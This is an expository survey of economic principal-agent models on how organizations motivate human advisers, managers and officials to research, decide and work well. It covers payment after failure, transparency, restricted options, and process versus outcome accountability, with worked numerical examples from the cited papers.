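A bonus for each faulty bridge he closes would also work, but it would have to be 0.37 because only 31% of warnings are right. It would also cost the city more, averaging 0.031 per bridge over all engineers, compared with 0.022 for the payment for false alarms. Able engineers would collect the bonus for closing bridges they would have closed anyway, but they would never collect the payment for false alarms because they never raise one.

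Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, found the same pattern in a more general model. An adviser recommends that an organization take either a safe option or a risky project, such as an acquisition or a product launch. He doesn't know how able he is, and his gain or loss from the project is a small, fixed fraction of the organization's. If he didn't care about his reputation, he would therefore recommend exactly the projects the organization wants. But a failed project hurts his reputation, and nobody sees the good projects he never recommends, so he is too cautious.

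The cheapest way to encourage him is to pay him only when a project fails. The payment needs to change his mind about the project he is least confident in recommending, which has a chance $c$ of success. He is more confident about most of his other recommendations, so their average chance of success, $\bar p$, is higher than $c$. For each recommendation, a unit of encouragement costs

$$\frac{\bar p}{c}\ \text{ through a success bonus,}\qquad \frac{1-\bar p}{1-c}\ \text{ through a payment after failure.}$$

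In their numerical example, $c$ is 0.508 and $\bar p$ is 0.629, so the bonus costs 1.24 and the payment after failure costs 0.75, which is 39% less. The adviser doesn't have to dislike risk for this saving to occur. The bonus is expensive because it mostly rewards projects that he would have recommended anyway.

But the organization shouldn't remove all of his excess caution. In the example, he would ideally recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success. His cutoff is 52.5% without payments, and the best contract lowers it only to 50.8%. Projects just above 50% are worth almost nothing on average, so the organization loses very little when he turns them down, and it saves on payments for all the others.

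The payment could be cash, a promise not to dismiss him or reduce his responsibilities after a failure, or severance pay if he leaves. If company rules limit what he can receive after a failure, the organization should pay up to that limit before adding a success bonus.

These payments work only if the principal can commit to them and can judge the outcome well enough to honour them. Voters can't offer a governor such a contract, and an official who wants only to look able has no reason to care which error harms voters more. The model also leaves out effort, and an adviser who gets paid after a failure might work less hard to prevent one. It also doesn't apply in the same way to an adviser who knows his own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Chen in which such advisers can recommend too many risky projects instead of too few.

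An organization can also protect an adviser by reviewing his risky recommendations before it carries them out. If outsiders see which ones it rejects, a rejection is as bad for his reputation as a failure, because both show that he recommended a bad project. If the rejections are confidential, outsiders can't distinguish them from safe advice, so a rejection hurts him less and the organization can pay him less for failures. But as the review catches more bad projects, he can become too willing to recommend risky ones. In the numerical example, this happens once a confidential review catches about 5% of bad projects, or a public one about 7%.

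## Does being watched make the agent better informed?

The fund manager in Prat's model gets his forecast without effort, but most managers have to do research. According to *Investment, rational inattention, and delegation*, making well-informed decisions is as important a task for chief executives and pension-fund managers as making an agreed project succeed. The agent has to work to find out which decision is best, and the principal usually can't see how much of this work he has done. Economists call this problem delegated expertise, after *Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987).

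### Paying for research and for using it

Suppose a company can replace its product with a new one that has a 40% chance of success. A manager can do research that costs him 0.1 and reveals whether the new product will succeed. He doesn't mind risk, and his pay can't fall below zero.

A bonus for a successful launch won't make him do the research. If he launches the product without it, he collects the bonus 40% of the time. If he does the research first, he still collects the bonus 40% of the time, but he has borne the cost. The owner therefore also has to pay him for deciding against a launch. Let $w_S$ be his pay after a successful launch and $w_K$ his pay if he keeps the old product. Research has to be at least as good for him as launching blindly and as keeping the old product blindly:

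$$0.4\,w_S+0.6\,w_K-0.1\;\ge\;0.4\,w_S \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\,w_S+0.6\,w_K-0.1\;\ge\; w_K$$

The cheapest solution is $w_K=1/6$ and $w_S=5/12$. His pay then averages 0.27, although the research costs him only 0.1.

This contract leaves him undecided before he does any research, which is when research is worth most to him. But he may not use his findings as the owner would like. Suppose a successful launch earns the company 3 and a failed one loses it 1, so that she wants to launch whenever the chance of success is above 1/4. If his research occasionally put the chance of success at 30%, he would then keep the old product, because a certain 1/6 is better for him than a 30% chance of 5/12. To make him follow her cutoff, she would have to raise $w_S$ to 2/3, which would raise his average pay to about 0.37. Demski and Sappington pointed out that hidden research creates this second problem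 even when carrying out the decision takes the agent no effort. The outcome is evidence of how well he prepared, so his pay has to depend on it, and this can distort his decision.

The owner overpays the manager partly because he has no better job to go to. If he could earn 1/6 elsewhere after costs, she would have to give him that much anyway. *Buying Opinions* (2025) shows more generally that, with two states and an agent who doesn't mind risk, the principal gets the research without waste if and only if she doesn't ask him to learn too much, given his costs and his other opportunities. If he dislikes risk, some waste is unavoidable, because he will learn only if his pay is uncertain.

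If the owner never found out whether a launch succeeded, she could pay the manager only for his decision. He would then choose whichever decision paid more and skip the research, unless he cared about the result himself. Even when paying for decisions helps, it can't motivate every kind of research, according to *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026). A noisy signal of the state can be enough, though. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025), the principal has only such a signal, and she can motivate a given piece of research roughly when the signal lets her reward a little more learning by the right amount.

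### When employers can see the choice

An agent without such a contract may do research to protect his reputation. Bar-Isaac's *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (2012) studies an agent who wants to look able and chooses between projects whose outcomes everyone sees. How much he knows about the projects depends on his ability and his effort. If the principal also sees which project he chooses, he leans towards projects that make him look able. This leads him to do more research if the outcomes of those projects depend strongly on information, and less if they don't.

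Suppose a consultant can run an advertising campaign on television or online. A fifth of consultants are stars, whose campaigns always succeed. The rest are ordinary, and each wants employers to think he is a star. An ordinary consultant's television campaign succeeds 60% of the time, whatever he knows about the customers. His online campaign succeeds 90% of the time if he has researched them and 40% if he hasn't.

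If employers expect ordinary consultants to do research, they believe a consultant who succeeds has a 22% chance of being a star and one who fails has no chance. When they see only the outcome, research lets an ordinary consultant switch from television to online, which raises his chance of success from 60% to 90%. That increase is worth $0.3\times0.22$, or about 0.065, to him.

Now suppose employers also see his choice, and stars always advertise online. A television campaign would reveal that he is ordinary, so he goes online whether or not he has done the research. Research raises his chance of success from 40% to 90%, which is worth 0.109 to him. If stars always use television, he uses television too, and research is worth nothing to him.

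| What employers see | Campaign that stars choose | Value of research to an ordinary consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Either | 0.065 |
| Outcome and choice | Online | 0.109 |
| Outcome and choice | Television | 0 |

If research costs 0.1 and stars favour online campaigns, showing employers the choice raises an ordinary consultant's success rate from 60% to 90%. If research costs 0.05 and stars favour television, showing them the choice lowers the rate from 90% to 60%. Showing employers the choice can also do harm when stars favour online campaigns, if research is too expensive. At a cost of 0.2, the consultant chooses an online campaign without doing research and succeeds only 40% of the time.

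Committees may benefit more reliably. In Gersbach and Hahn's two-period model, from *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees*, members gather more information under transparency, so the committee makes more correct decisions at first. The principal usually gains later as well, except when transparency leads the less efficient members to become as well informed as the efficient ones. The members are generally worse off.

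### Advice that nobody tries

A good outcome can improve an expert's reputation only if someone acts on his advice. In *Endogenous Vindication*, described earlier, a client's effort affects whether a project succeeds. The client can't start the project without the expert's certificate, so an expert who withholds every certificate can never be proved right.

As the earlier example showed, a failure hurts the expert's reputation more when the client worked hard, while a success helps it equally however hard the client worked. In that example, one success and one failure together therefore raise the expert's reputation if clients make little effort and lower it if they make a lot.

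Lukyanov and Vlasova use this to separate two kinds of help for clients. Lowering the fixed cost of starting a project never reduces the supply of advice, but making effort easier for clients can end the advice permanently, because they then work harder. The paper proves that this can happen, but not that it usually does. If the public occasionally sees results from the expert's routine work, it eventually learns how able he is, but clients may still lose years of useful advice.

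### Watching the research itself

The principal might avoid these problems by watching the agent do the research. In a 2009 talk on his model, Bar-Isaac noted that the agent's effort can also rise or fall when the principal sees his information directly. Later work compares open information gathering, where the principal sees what the agent investigates, with hidden gathering, where she sees only what he chooses to show her.

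Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, found that the principal never prefers open gathering, in which the principal sees what the agent investigated but learns the result only if the agent certifies it. In their main example, a manager (the agent) wants investors (the principal) to value his firm as highly as possible, while investors want an accurate estimate. The manager can investigate the firm's value and pay a fee to have his findings certified.

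Suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and certification costs 0.25. An investigation costs the manager 0.2 times the average squared change in his own estimate.

Under open gathering, he doesn't investigate at all. Good and bad findings balance out, so the investors' estimate averages 0.5 whatever he does. If they see him do nothing, their estimate is still 0.5, and he avoids the effort of investigating.

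When information gathering is hidden, the manager can't show that he has gathered none. If investors assumed he hadn't, they would value the firm at 0.5 whenever he was silent. He could then check whether its value was above 7/9 and, if it was, pay 0.25 to certify this and raise their estimate to 0.89. He would gain about 0.02 on average after all costs, so investors can't keep valuing the firm at 0.5 when he is silent. In equilibrium, he checks whether the value is above 0.5 and certifies it if so. Investors estimate 0.75 when they see a certificate and 0.25 when they don't. Their average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.021, and the manager's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.36.

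The fee is part of the reason the manager investigates. If it were below 0.05, he would pay to certify an average value without investigating. When his research is hidden, he learns only whether the value is above some threshold, even if research costs almost nothing, because finer details don't help him.

These results hold if the manager wants a high estimate whatever the firm is worth, and if he values equal increases in the estimate equally. Information then has no value to him on average, so he avoids it if he can do so credibly. Whitmeyer and Zhang also assume that he can't falsify evidence, and they suggest that gathering evidence openly might sometimes be better where people can hide what they find.

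An agent can also end up doing more research when nobody can see how much he does. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which the agent may do this to counter the suspicion that he is showing only his best results.

### When the agent wants to know too

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, reached the opposite conclusion when the agent's aims are close to the principal's. Her agent is a company that would itself withdraw a product it knew was unsafe, but would accept more risk than the regulator.

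An example with a single trial illustrates her result. Suppose a drug on the market has a 60% chance of being safe, and the regulator wants to keep it on the market if that chance is at least 50%. If the drug is safe, the trial proves it safe 80% of the time. If it is unsafe, the trial proves it unsafe 50% of the time. Otherwise the trial is inconclusive, and the chance that the drug is safe falls to 37.5%. The trial costs the company nothing.

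If the regulator sees every result, she withdraws the drug after an inconclusive trial. A company that would keep selling it at a 30% chance of safety runs the trial anyway, because it wants to know whether the drug is dangerous. A company that would keep selling it at a 10% chance doesn't run the trial. If trials are hidden, both companies run one and report only proof of danger. When the regulator hears nothing, the chance that the drug is safe is 75%, so she leaves it on the market.

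| Lowest chance of safety the company accepts | Right decisions, open trials | Right decisions, hidden trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 80% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% |

The regulator should therefore watch the cautious company but not the reckless one. Herresthal argues that public registries of drug trials may improve decisions when the conflict of interest is small and harm everyone when it is large. This comparison uses the equilibrium the company likes best. In another equilibrium, the regulator treats silence as bad news, and the company behaves as if the regulator could see its trials.

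The regulator can do slightly better with the reckless company by seeing its results some of the time. The company will still run the trial if the chance that she sees the result is at most 23%. At 23%, she makes the right decision 82% of the time.

### Taking away the safe option

A principal can also push an agent to learn by limiting the agent's choices, as Dezsö Szalay showed in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (2005). An agent who hasn't done any research can often choose a safe compromise. If the principal forbids the compromise, the agent has more to lose by staying uninformed.

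Suppose the best investment is 0 or 1 with probability 40% each and 0.5 with probability 20%, and the loss is the square of the error. The manager wants what is best for the company, but he bears the cost of research. Without research, he would invest 0.5, for an average loss of 0.2, so he does the research only if it costs him less than 0.2. If the chief executive permits only 0 and 1, the average loss rises to 0.45 without research and 0.05 with it, so he is willing to do the research at a cost of up to 0.4.

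| Cost of research | Company's loss with any amount allowed | Company's loss with only 0 and 1 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The chief executive only has to observe the investment, not the research or its result. But she also has to know roughly how much effort the research takes the manager. If it takes little, the restriction rules out a useful option without any benefit, and if it takes a great deal, he skips it and guesses between two extremes. Ball and Gao found that the restriction can do her less harm when the manager is somewhat biased, because without research he would then make a different decision from the one she would make.

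*Constraining to Motivate* applies a similar idea to officials who want to keep their jobs. An official chooses between the status quo, a moderate reform and a radical one. His superiors see only his choice when they decide whether to keep him. Some officials are aligned with their superiors and want the policy that suits the circumstances, while misaligned ones always want the status quo and never study the problem.

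Suppose the status quo, the moderate reform and the radical reform have the values 0, 1 and 3, and are right 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The loss is again the square of the error, and keeping his job is worth 2 to an official. If all three policies are available, an official who chooses the status quo looks misaligned and loses his job. Any official can choose the moderate reform without losing his job, so an aligned official gains from studying the problem only when the radical reform turns out to be right, which makes studying worth 0.8 to him.

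If superiors rule out the status quo, misaligned officials choose the moderate reform because it is now the closest to what they want. Superiors then have reason to replace anyone who chooses it and keep anyone who chooses the radical reform. An aligned official won't choose the radical reform without studying the problem, since it is usually wrong. But if he studies the problem, he can choose the radical reform when it is right and keep his job too, so studying is now worth 1.2 to him.

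The table applies the model's formulas to a case where studying costs 1.1.

| Policies allowed | Value of studying to an aligned official | Average loss from an aligned official | Average loss from a misaligned official |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No status quo | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| No moderate reform | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| No radical reform | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All three, with his job secure | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

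Ruling out the moderate reform gives the agent the strongest reason to study, but it removes the policy that is most often right. The agent has no more reason to study if the radical reform is ruled out, because the safe choice is still available. Job security, which Maskin and Tirole recommend for some decisions, makes studying worth more than it is when all three policies are allowed and the agent's job is at risk, but not enough to justify the effort here.

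These gains aren't certain. With the status quo ruled out, there is also an equilibrium in which every official chooses the moderate reform without studying and keeps his job, which leaves his superiors as well off as before. If officials had more options between moderate and radical, they might choose something slightly bolder than they should to look aligned. The paper applies its argument to China's local policy experiments, where officials in the pilot areas had to try some reform and often won promotion if it succeeded. It acknowledges that geography, investment and central support also mattered.

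### Hiring someone less sure

A principal who can't observe research may be able to choose an agent who wants to do it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, but they may disagree about which one is more likely to be right.

Suppose the president is 80% sure that policy R is right, and that studying the question would reveal the answer for certain. A minister who agrees with her expects to be right 80% of the time without studying. If a right decision is worth 1, he gains only 0.2 from studying, so he will do it only if the effort is worth less than that to him. A minister who thinks the two policies are equally likely to be right gains 0.5, so he is willing to put in more effort. The president therefore does best to appoint the undecided minister.

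In their full model, the minister also chooses what to investigate and how thoroughly, and a minister whose opinions differ from the president's will make some decisions she dislikes. Suppose she is 80% sure that policy R is right, and research takes enough effort that the minister stops once he is 80% sure either way. A minister who shares her opinion does no research, and she expects him to be right 80% of the time. An undecided minister does the most research, but she expects him to choose the other policy too often and also be right 80% of the time. The best minister starts out 67% sure of R, and she expects him to be right 85% of the time. With two policies, the model implies that the best minister's odds are the square root of the president's, which in this example are 2 to 1 for him and 4 to 1 for her.

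The president could get the same behaviour from a minister who shares her opinion by paying him each time he chooses the other policy. In this example, the payment would have to be about 0.29, and he would collect it 16% of the time. This would cost her 0.047 per decision, nearly all of the 0.053 she gains from better decisions, unless she could cut his salary to match. Ilinov and colleagues show that payments for outcomes can't improve on choosing the right minister either, and that restricting his options is typically worse. It also makes no difference whether he decides himself or only recommends a policy.

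This is another exception to the ally principle, since the best agent is not the one who agrees with the principal most. To choose the best agent, the principal must know what candidates believed before they did any research. Ilinov and colleagues assume she does, perhaps because experts build their reputations on well-known positions.

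## Should the principal also watch how a decision is carried out?

The minister does his research before he decides, but much of an agent's work comes after the decision. A well-chosen reform can still fail if the official in charge neglects it. His superiors see whether he launched it and, in time, whether it worked. They could also send inspectors to check how hard he is working on it. In the May 2026 version of *Motivating Careerists*, Liu examines whether they should.

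### The reform model

Liu's official privately knows whether a reform is good, and he chooses between the reform and the status quo. A good reform succeeds with a probability equal to his effort $e$, while a bad one always fails. Effort lowers his payoff by $e^2/\lambda$, so the same effort lowers it less when $\lambda$ is higher.

A fraction $\pi$ of officials are aligned with their superiors. Compared with the status quo, aligned officials gain $v$ from a successful reform and lose $v$ from a failed one. Misaligned officials lose $v$ from any reform. Both kinds value keeping their job at $R$. The superiors can't commit to a rule for reappointment, so they keep an official only if he seems at least as likely to be aligned as a replacement.

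Consider an aligned official who knows that the reform is good, with $v=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. If his career doesn't depend on the reform, he would choose his effort to maximize

$$e-(1-e)-2e^2$$

The best effort is 0.5. The reform then succeeds half the time, so his gains and losses from it cancel out, and he is left with an effort cost of 0.5. He gets 0 from the status quo, so he doesn't launch the reform.

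Now suppose that his superiors reappoint him only if he launches a reform and it succeeds, and that reappointment is worth 1 to him. He would maximize $3e-1-2e^2$ by choosing an effort of 0.75, for a payoff of 0.125, so he launches the reform. This assumes that he loses his job if he keeps the status quo. If he could keep his job by doing nothing, that would be worth 1 to him, and he would not launch the reform.

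With these numbers, however, the superiors wouldn't stick to their rule. A misaligned official could get at most −0.875 from launching the reform, so he would rather lose his job. Only aligned officials would launch it, and the superiors would want to keep them even if it failed. But an official who expects this will put in an effort of only 0.5. This matches Liu's formula for weak career rewards, under which an official in this position keeps his job after a failure with probability 1.

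A threat to dismiss officials after a failure is credible only if misaligned officials also attempt reforms, which they do only if the job is worth at least $2\sqrt{v/\lambda}$, or about 2.8 here. Liu also assumes that effort is burdensome enough that nobody would choose to make success certain. This assumption fails if $\lambda=0.5$ and the job is worth that much. Both conditions hold if $\lambda=0.25$, $v=1$ and $R=4.5$.

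### What officials do in each regime

The table shows how officials behave with those values. Full observation can lead to two different outcomes.

| What superiors see | Aligned official, good reform | Misaligned official, good reform | Either official, bad reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Effort of 0.25 | Reform with no effort | Reform with no effort |
| Decision and outcome | Effort of 0.81 | Effort of 0.56 | Status quo |
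| Decision, outcome and effort, if aligned officials stand out | Effort of 0.94 | Status quo | Status quo |
| Decision, outcome and effort, if all behave alike | Between 0.25 and 0.94 | The same effort | The same effort |

If superiors see only the decision, they reappoint everyone who launches a reform. An official who keeps the status quo would lose a job worth 4.5, while a failed reform lowers his payoff by only 1. So every official launches a reform, including those who know it will fail. This is pandering, as in the tax example. Effort also falls, because officials keep their jobs whether or not the reform works. An aligned official works only as hard as he would with no career at stake.

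If superiors also see the outcome, they reappoint only officials whose reforms succeed. An aligned official then wants the reform to succeed for its own sake as well as to keep his job, so he chooses effort $\lambda(v+R/2)$. A misaligned official wants only to keep his job, so he chooses $\lambda R/2$. No official launches a bad reform, because it would fail and he would lose his job anyway.

This reward is credible because aligned officials succeed more often. If half of all officials are aligned, a success raises the chance that an official is aligned from 50% to 59%, and a failure lowers it to 30%. The superiors therefore want to keep those who succeed and replace those who fail, even though no contract obliges them to.

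The superiors' treatment of officials who keep the status quo is less robust. In this regime, both kinds of official keep it whenever the reform is bad, so an official who does nothing is exactly as likely to be aligned as a replacement. The superiors have to dismiss him even though he made the right decision and they gain nothing by it. If finding a replacement cost them anything, they would rather keep him, but if they did, no official would ever launch a reform. Liu shows that such inaction is a possible equilibrium in all three regimes and sets it aside as uninteresting.

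### Why superiors forgive a diligent failure

Suppose inspectors report that an official worked very hard on a good reform, but it failed. Once his superiors know his effort, the failure tells them nothing more about his aims, because for a given effort success depends only on luck. If his effort has convinced them that he shares their aims, they keep him. Concern for his career then motivates him to show enough effort to convince them, but not to make the reform succeed.

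This can weaken his incentive considerably. When the job is worth 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, an official whose superiors see everything puts in an effort of 0.5, the same as if his career were not at stake. A binding promise to reappoint him only after a success would raise his effort to 0.75.

Holmstrom's factory owner could also ignore the outcome once she saw the repairman's effort, but she could write the effort she wanted into his contract. Liu's superiors can't set a standard in this way. An aligned official has to work hard enough that a misaligned one wouldn't imitate him. When the job is worth 4.5 and $\lambda=0.25$, imitation stops paying when

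$$4.5-1-4e^2\le 0$$

or at an effort of about 0.94. This is more than the 0.81 that he would supply if his superiors saw only the decision and outcome. So a valuable job can make full observation a stronger incentive than a reward for success.

But officials may instead all launch a reform and put in the same effort, and the superiors then keep them all because nobody stands out. In that case, even an official who knows that the reform is bad works hard on it, since slacking would make him look misaligned. If the job were worth more than 5, an aligned official couldn't set himself apart even with an effort of 1, because a misaligned official would lose only 5 by imitating him.

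Officials would behave the same way if their superiors saw only their decision and effort, because the superiors ignore the outcome anyway. Inspectors therefore have the same effect on officials whether their reports arrive before a reform's results or with them.

### Which regime is best for the principal?

The next table assumes that half of all reforms are good and half of all officials are aligned. Policy gains are relative to the status quo.

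| What superiors see | Average policy gain | Chance that the next official is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | −0.88 | 50% |
| Decision and outcome | 0.19 | 53% |
| Decision, outcome and effort, if aligned officials stand out | 0.22 | 63% |
| Decision, outcome and effort, if all behave alike | −0.75 to −0.06 | 50% |

Liu proves that it is always worst for the principal to see only the decision. In that case, officials launch bad reforms and neglect good ones, and the result is worse than having no reforms at all.

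Full observation is best in this example if aligned officials stand out. It also gives the superiors the best chance of having an aligned official next time, so it is the best choice whenever they care enough about that. Its disadvantage is that misaligned officials no longer carry out good reforms. With fewer than about a third of officials aligned, policy would be better if the superiors saw only the decision and outcome.

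If all officials behave alike under full observation, inspectors make policy worse unless more than about two-thirds of reforms are good and officials settle on an effort level near the top of the range.

Liu emphasizes that a principal may do better not to watch the agent's effort. But as long as aligned officials can stand out, they nearly always work harder when their superiors see everything. With $v=1$, they work harder without inspectors only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.33 and 0.38, and the model's assumptions don't allow a higher $\lambda$. The main arguments against inspectors are therefore that misaligned officials would do less useful work under them and that everyone might behave alike.

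Liu also considers an official whose job is secure. Such an official would always keep the status quo, because even a good reform isn't worth the effort to him. Superiors who see the decision and outcome do better with an official who can lose his job if $\lambda R$ is at least 1.

The superiors could also make the decision themselves and order the official to carry out the reform. Suppose they can enforce an effort of 0.9. If half of all reforms are good, they lose 0.1 on average by giving the order, but gain 0.19 by leaving the decision to him and observing the outcome. If nine in ten are good, they gain 0.62 by giving the order and 0.34 by leaving the decision to him. Giving orders makes sense when the superiors hardly need the official's information and can make him work.

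These results depend on what misaligned officials want. In an extension, Liu supposes that they want reforms to fail. Officials then launch reforms only if their superiors see the decision and outcome but not the effort. They keep the status quo if their superiors see only the decision or see all three. However, this assumes that superiors who see all three would take any reform as a sign of disloyalty, even if the official had worked hard on it.

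### Reforms for show

Liu applies the model to "face innovation" in China, in which local officials launch reforms mainly to look progressive. They usually leave their posts within three years, often before anyone knows whether the reform worked, so their superiors may have to judge them by the decision alone.

The political scientist Jessica Teets proposed judging officials both by their efforts to make reforms last and by the reforms' long-term results, even after the officials have moved. Liu agrees that superiors need to see more, but doubts that they would penalize an official for bad results after watching him do everything right. Liu so suggests that if the central government wants to reward results, it should leave officials alone while they carry out reforms.

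Liu doesn't test this with data but cites Shaoda Wang and David Yang, who argue that promotions in China are influenced by the outcomes of reforms and not by the decisions to launch them. If they're right, superiors there may already see more than the decision.

### Judging people by their methods or their results

Psychologists have run experiments on a similar choice between process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a judgment, and outcome accountability, where only the result counts. Liu's superiors judge officials by outcome when they can't see effort. When they see everything, they judge by process, even though they could also use the outcome.

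*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed an already extensive literature to find out when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Most of the early experiments comparing process and outcome accountability favoured process, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). People who had to explain their methods were less likely to keep investing in a failing project, searched for information more thoroughly and gave more realistic probabilities. One explanation is that they felt safe as long as they could defend their procedure, whereas pressure for results made others anxious and rigid.

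Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to most organizations. Participants usually didn't know which procedures the evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of something they could defend to anyone. Employees often know the approved procedure and can follow it. The experimenters also tended to promise the process group an interview about their thinking, while the outcome group often got only a bonus for good results, so the process group may have done better because they felt respected.

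The timing of accountability can also matter. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock contrasted people who try to anticipate reasonable objections with people who have to answer for something they can't undo. He said the second group put most of their effort into justifying what they did, and become more extreme and rigid. If inspectors arrive after an official has launched a reform, he might therefore defend it when he should be fixing it. Liu's model leaves out this possibility.

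### Simple and complex tasks

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. On average, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability (95% confidence interval from 0.03 lower to 0.21 higher). But the result varied with the task. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, and 0.96 higher under process accountability in the three with simple tasks.

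The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and the complexity ratings are debatable. Inventing ideas for a new product, for instance, counted as a simple task. The data also seem to contain mistakes, since the paper lists nobody in the process group of one experiment and gives two unrelated experiments identical group sizes.

Other research partly supports the pattern. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several pieces of information. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple, but this advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks, in which people had to consider the information as a whole. But *Justifying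 the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments, one with each kind of task, in which having to justify a judgment made people less confident but no more or less accurate.

### Ten months of forecasting

One experiment that Sharon and colleagues include is much closer to real work than the others. It was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test, and they could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

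The organizers gave all the forecasters in the main comparison the same training, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of evaluation. They scored the outcome group only on accuracy. Half of the process group's score came from visible activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations. The organizers told this group that bad luck wouldn't lower their scores. A third group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

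The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores 0.125. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast and how often a reader changed a forecast after seeing a group member's explanation.

| What the score depended on | Brier score | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
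|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The difference in accuracy between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations. It was smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.02 points on the Brier scale. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

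The process group did write more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. An organization that wants its staff to learn from each other may therefore benefit from process accountability, even if each person's own judgments get slightly worse.

The tournament's results fit Liu's model in two ways. People whose scores depended on process followed the guidelines more diligently but weren't more accurate, much as Liu's officials work to meet a visible standard rather than to succeed. Evaluating both process and accuracy also produced no better forecasts than evaluating accuracy alone.

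But the experiment didn't test Liu's explanation. The organizers had fixed the scoring formula in advance, so they couldn't forgive a bad forecast because someone had worked hard on it. Forecasters also didn't need to prove that they shared the organizers' aims. The widening gap suggests that the outcome group learned more from experience, which Liu's official can't do because he handles only one reform.

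The inspectors in Liu's model also have a much better measure than the tournament's organizers did. In the tournament, a forecaster could raise his process score by adding links that didn't improve his forecast. Liu's inspectors see exactly the effort that determines whether a good reform will succeed, so an official can't impress them with useless work. If real inspectors see only meetings and progress reports, they may get more of those without getting better reforms, as in the multitask model.

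### Rewarding results within limits

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss how intelligence agencies should evaluate their analysts. US standards from 2007 mostly concern methods, such as describing the quality of sources and considering alternative explanations. The last standard calls for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy can be hard to establish.

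Supporters of process accountability argue that analysts can't control events and that people manipulate measures of results. At the food company Heinz, for example, managers received bonuses only if earnings rose, so they changed the timing of shipments to show steady growth. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that rules about method can become rituals, and that analysts may work on looking rigorous instead of understanding the world.

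Some financial firms reward traders for profits but also limit the risks they may take. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a trader can lose his job for making "too much money" if he broke the limits to do it. Liu argues that no principal can credibly tie rewards to both effort and outcomes, because she won't want to punish an agent who worked hard and failed. A financial firm is instead tempted to forgive a trader who broke the rules and succeeded. It can resist more easily if it wrote the limits down beforehand and can prove that he exceeded them.

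## Can a principal keep a promise not to look?

Prat's investor does better if she promises not to look at her fund manager's portfolio, because he then follows his research. But once he has bought the portfolio, looking at it can only help her, so he may not believe the promise.

### The temptation to look

Prat showed that the investor gains most from breaking her promise not to look at the portfolio when she most needs to make it. When ability matters mainly in technology years, a portfolio of technology shares is strong evidence of ability. A manager who expects her to look therefore conforms, but she also learns a lot by looking at the portfolio of a manager who didn't expect it.

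The table shows variations on Prat's example. In every row, able managers' research is right 75% of the time overall, and ordinary managers' research is worthless. The last column assumes, as before, that the investor compares the manager with a rival at the end of the year.

| Able managers right in technology years | Able managers right in blue-chip years | If managers expect her to look | Rise in the chance of an able manager next year if she looks unexpectedly |
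|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | They ignore their research | 1.25 points |
| 95% | 55% | They ignore their research | 0.77 points |
| 80% | 70% | They follow their research | 0.05 points |

If the investor can look without anyone finding out, her promise not to look has no effect. The manager knows she will look, so he ignores his research, and she gets a good return only half the time.

But she benefits from looking only if she acts on what she sees, and that may reveal that she looked. Take the first row, and suppose a manager buys blue chips and has a good year. Judging by the return alone, the investor thinks there is a 60% chance that he is able, so she would keep him over a rival who has a 55% chance of being able. Once she has seen the portfolio, she lowers her estimate to 50% and replaces him. Other managers who see her dismiss him after a good year can guess that she looked.

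An investor who will employ more managers therefore has a reason to keep her word. In the first row, a secret look raises next year's chance of a good return by only 0.3 percentage points. If managers stop trusting her, she loses 12.5 points a year. Losing their trust for just one year would outweigh the gain from looking if the chance of discovery were above 2.5%. She also doesn't need to keep the promise perfectly, since managers in this example follow their research as long as she looks no more than two-sevenths of the time.

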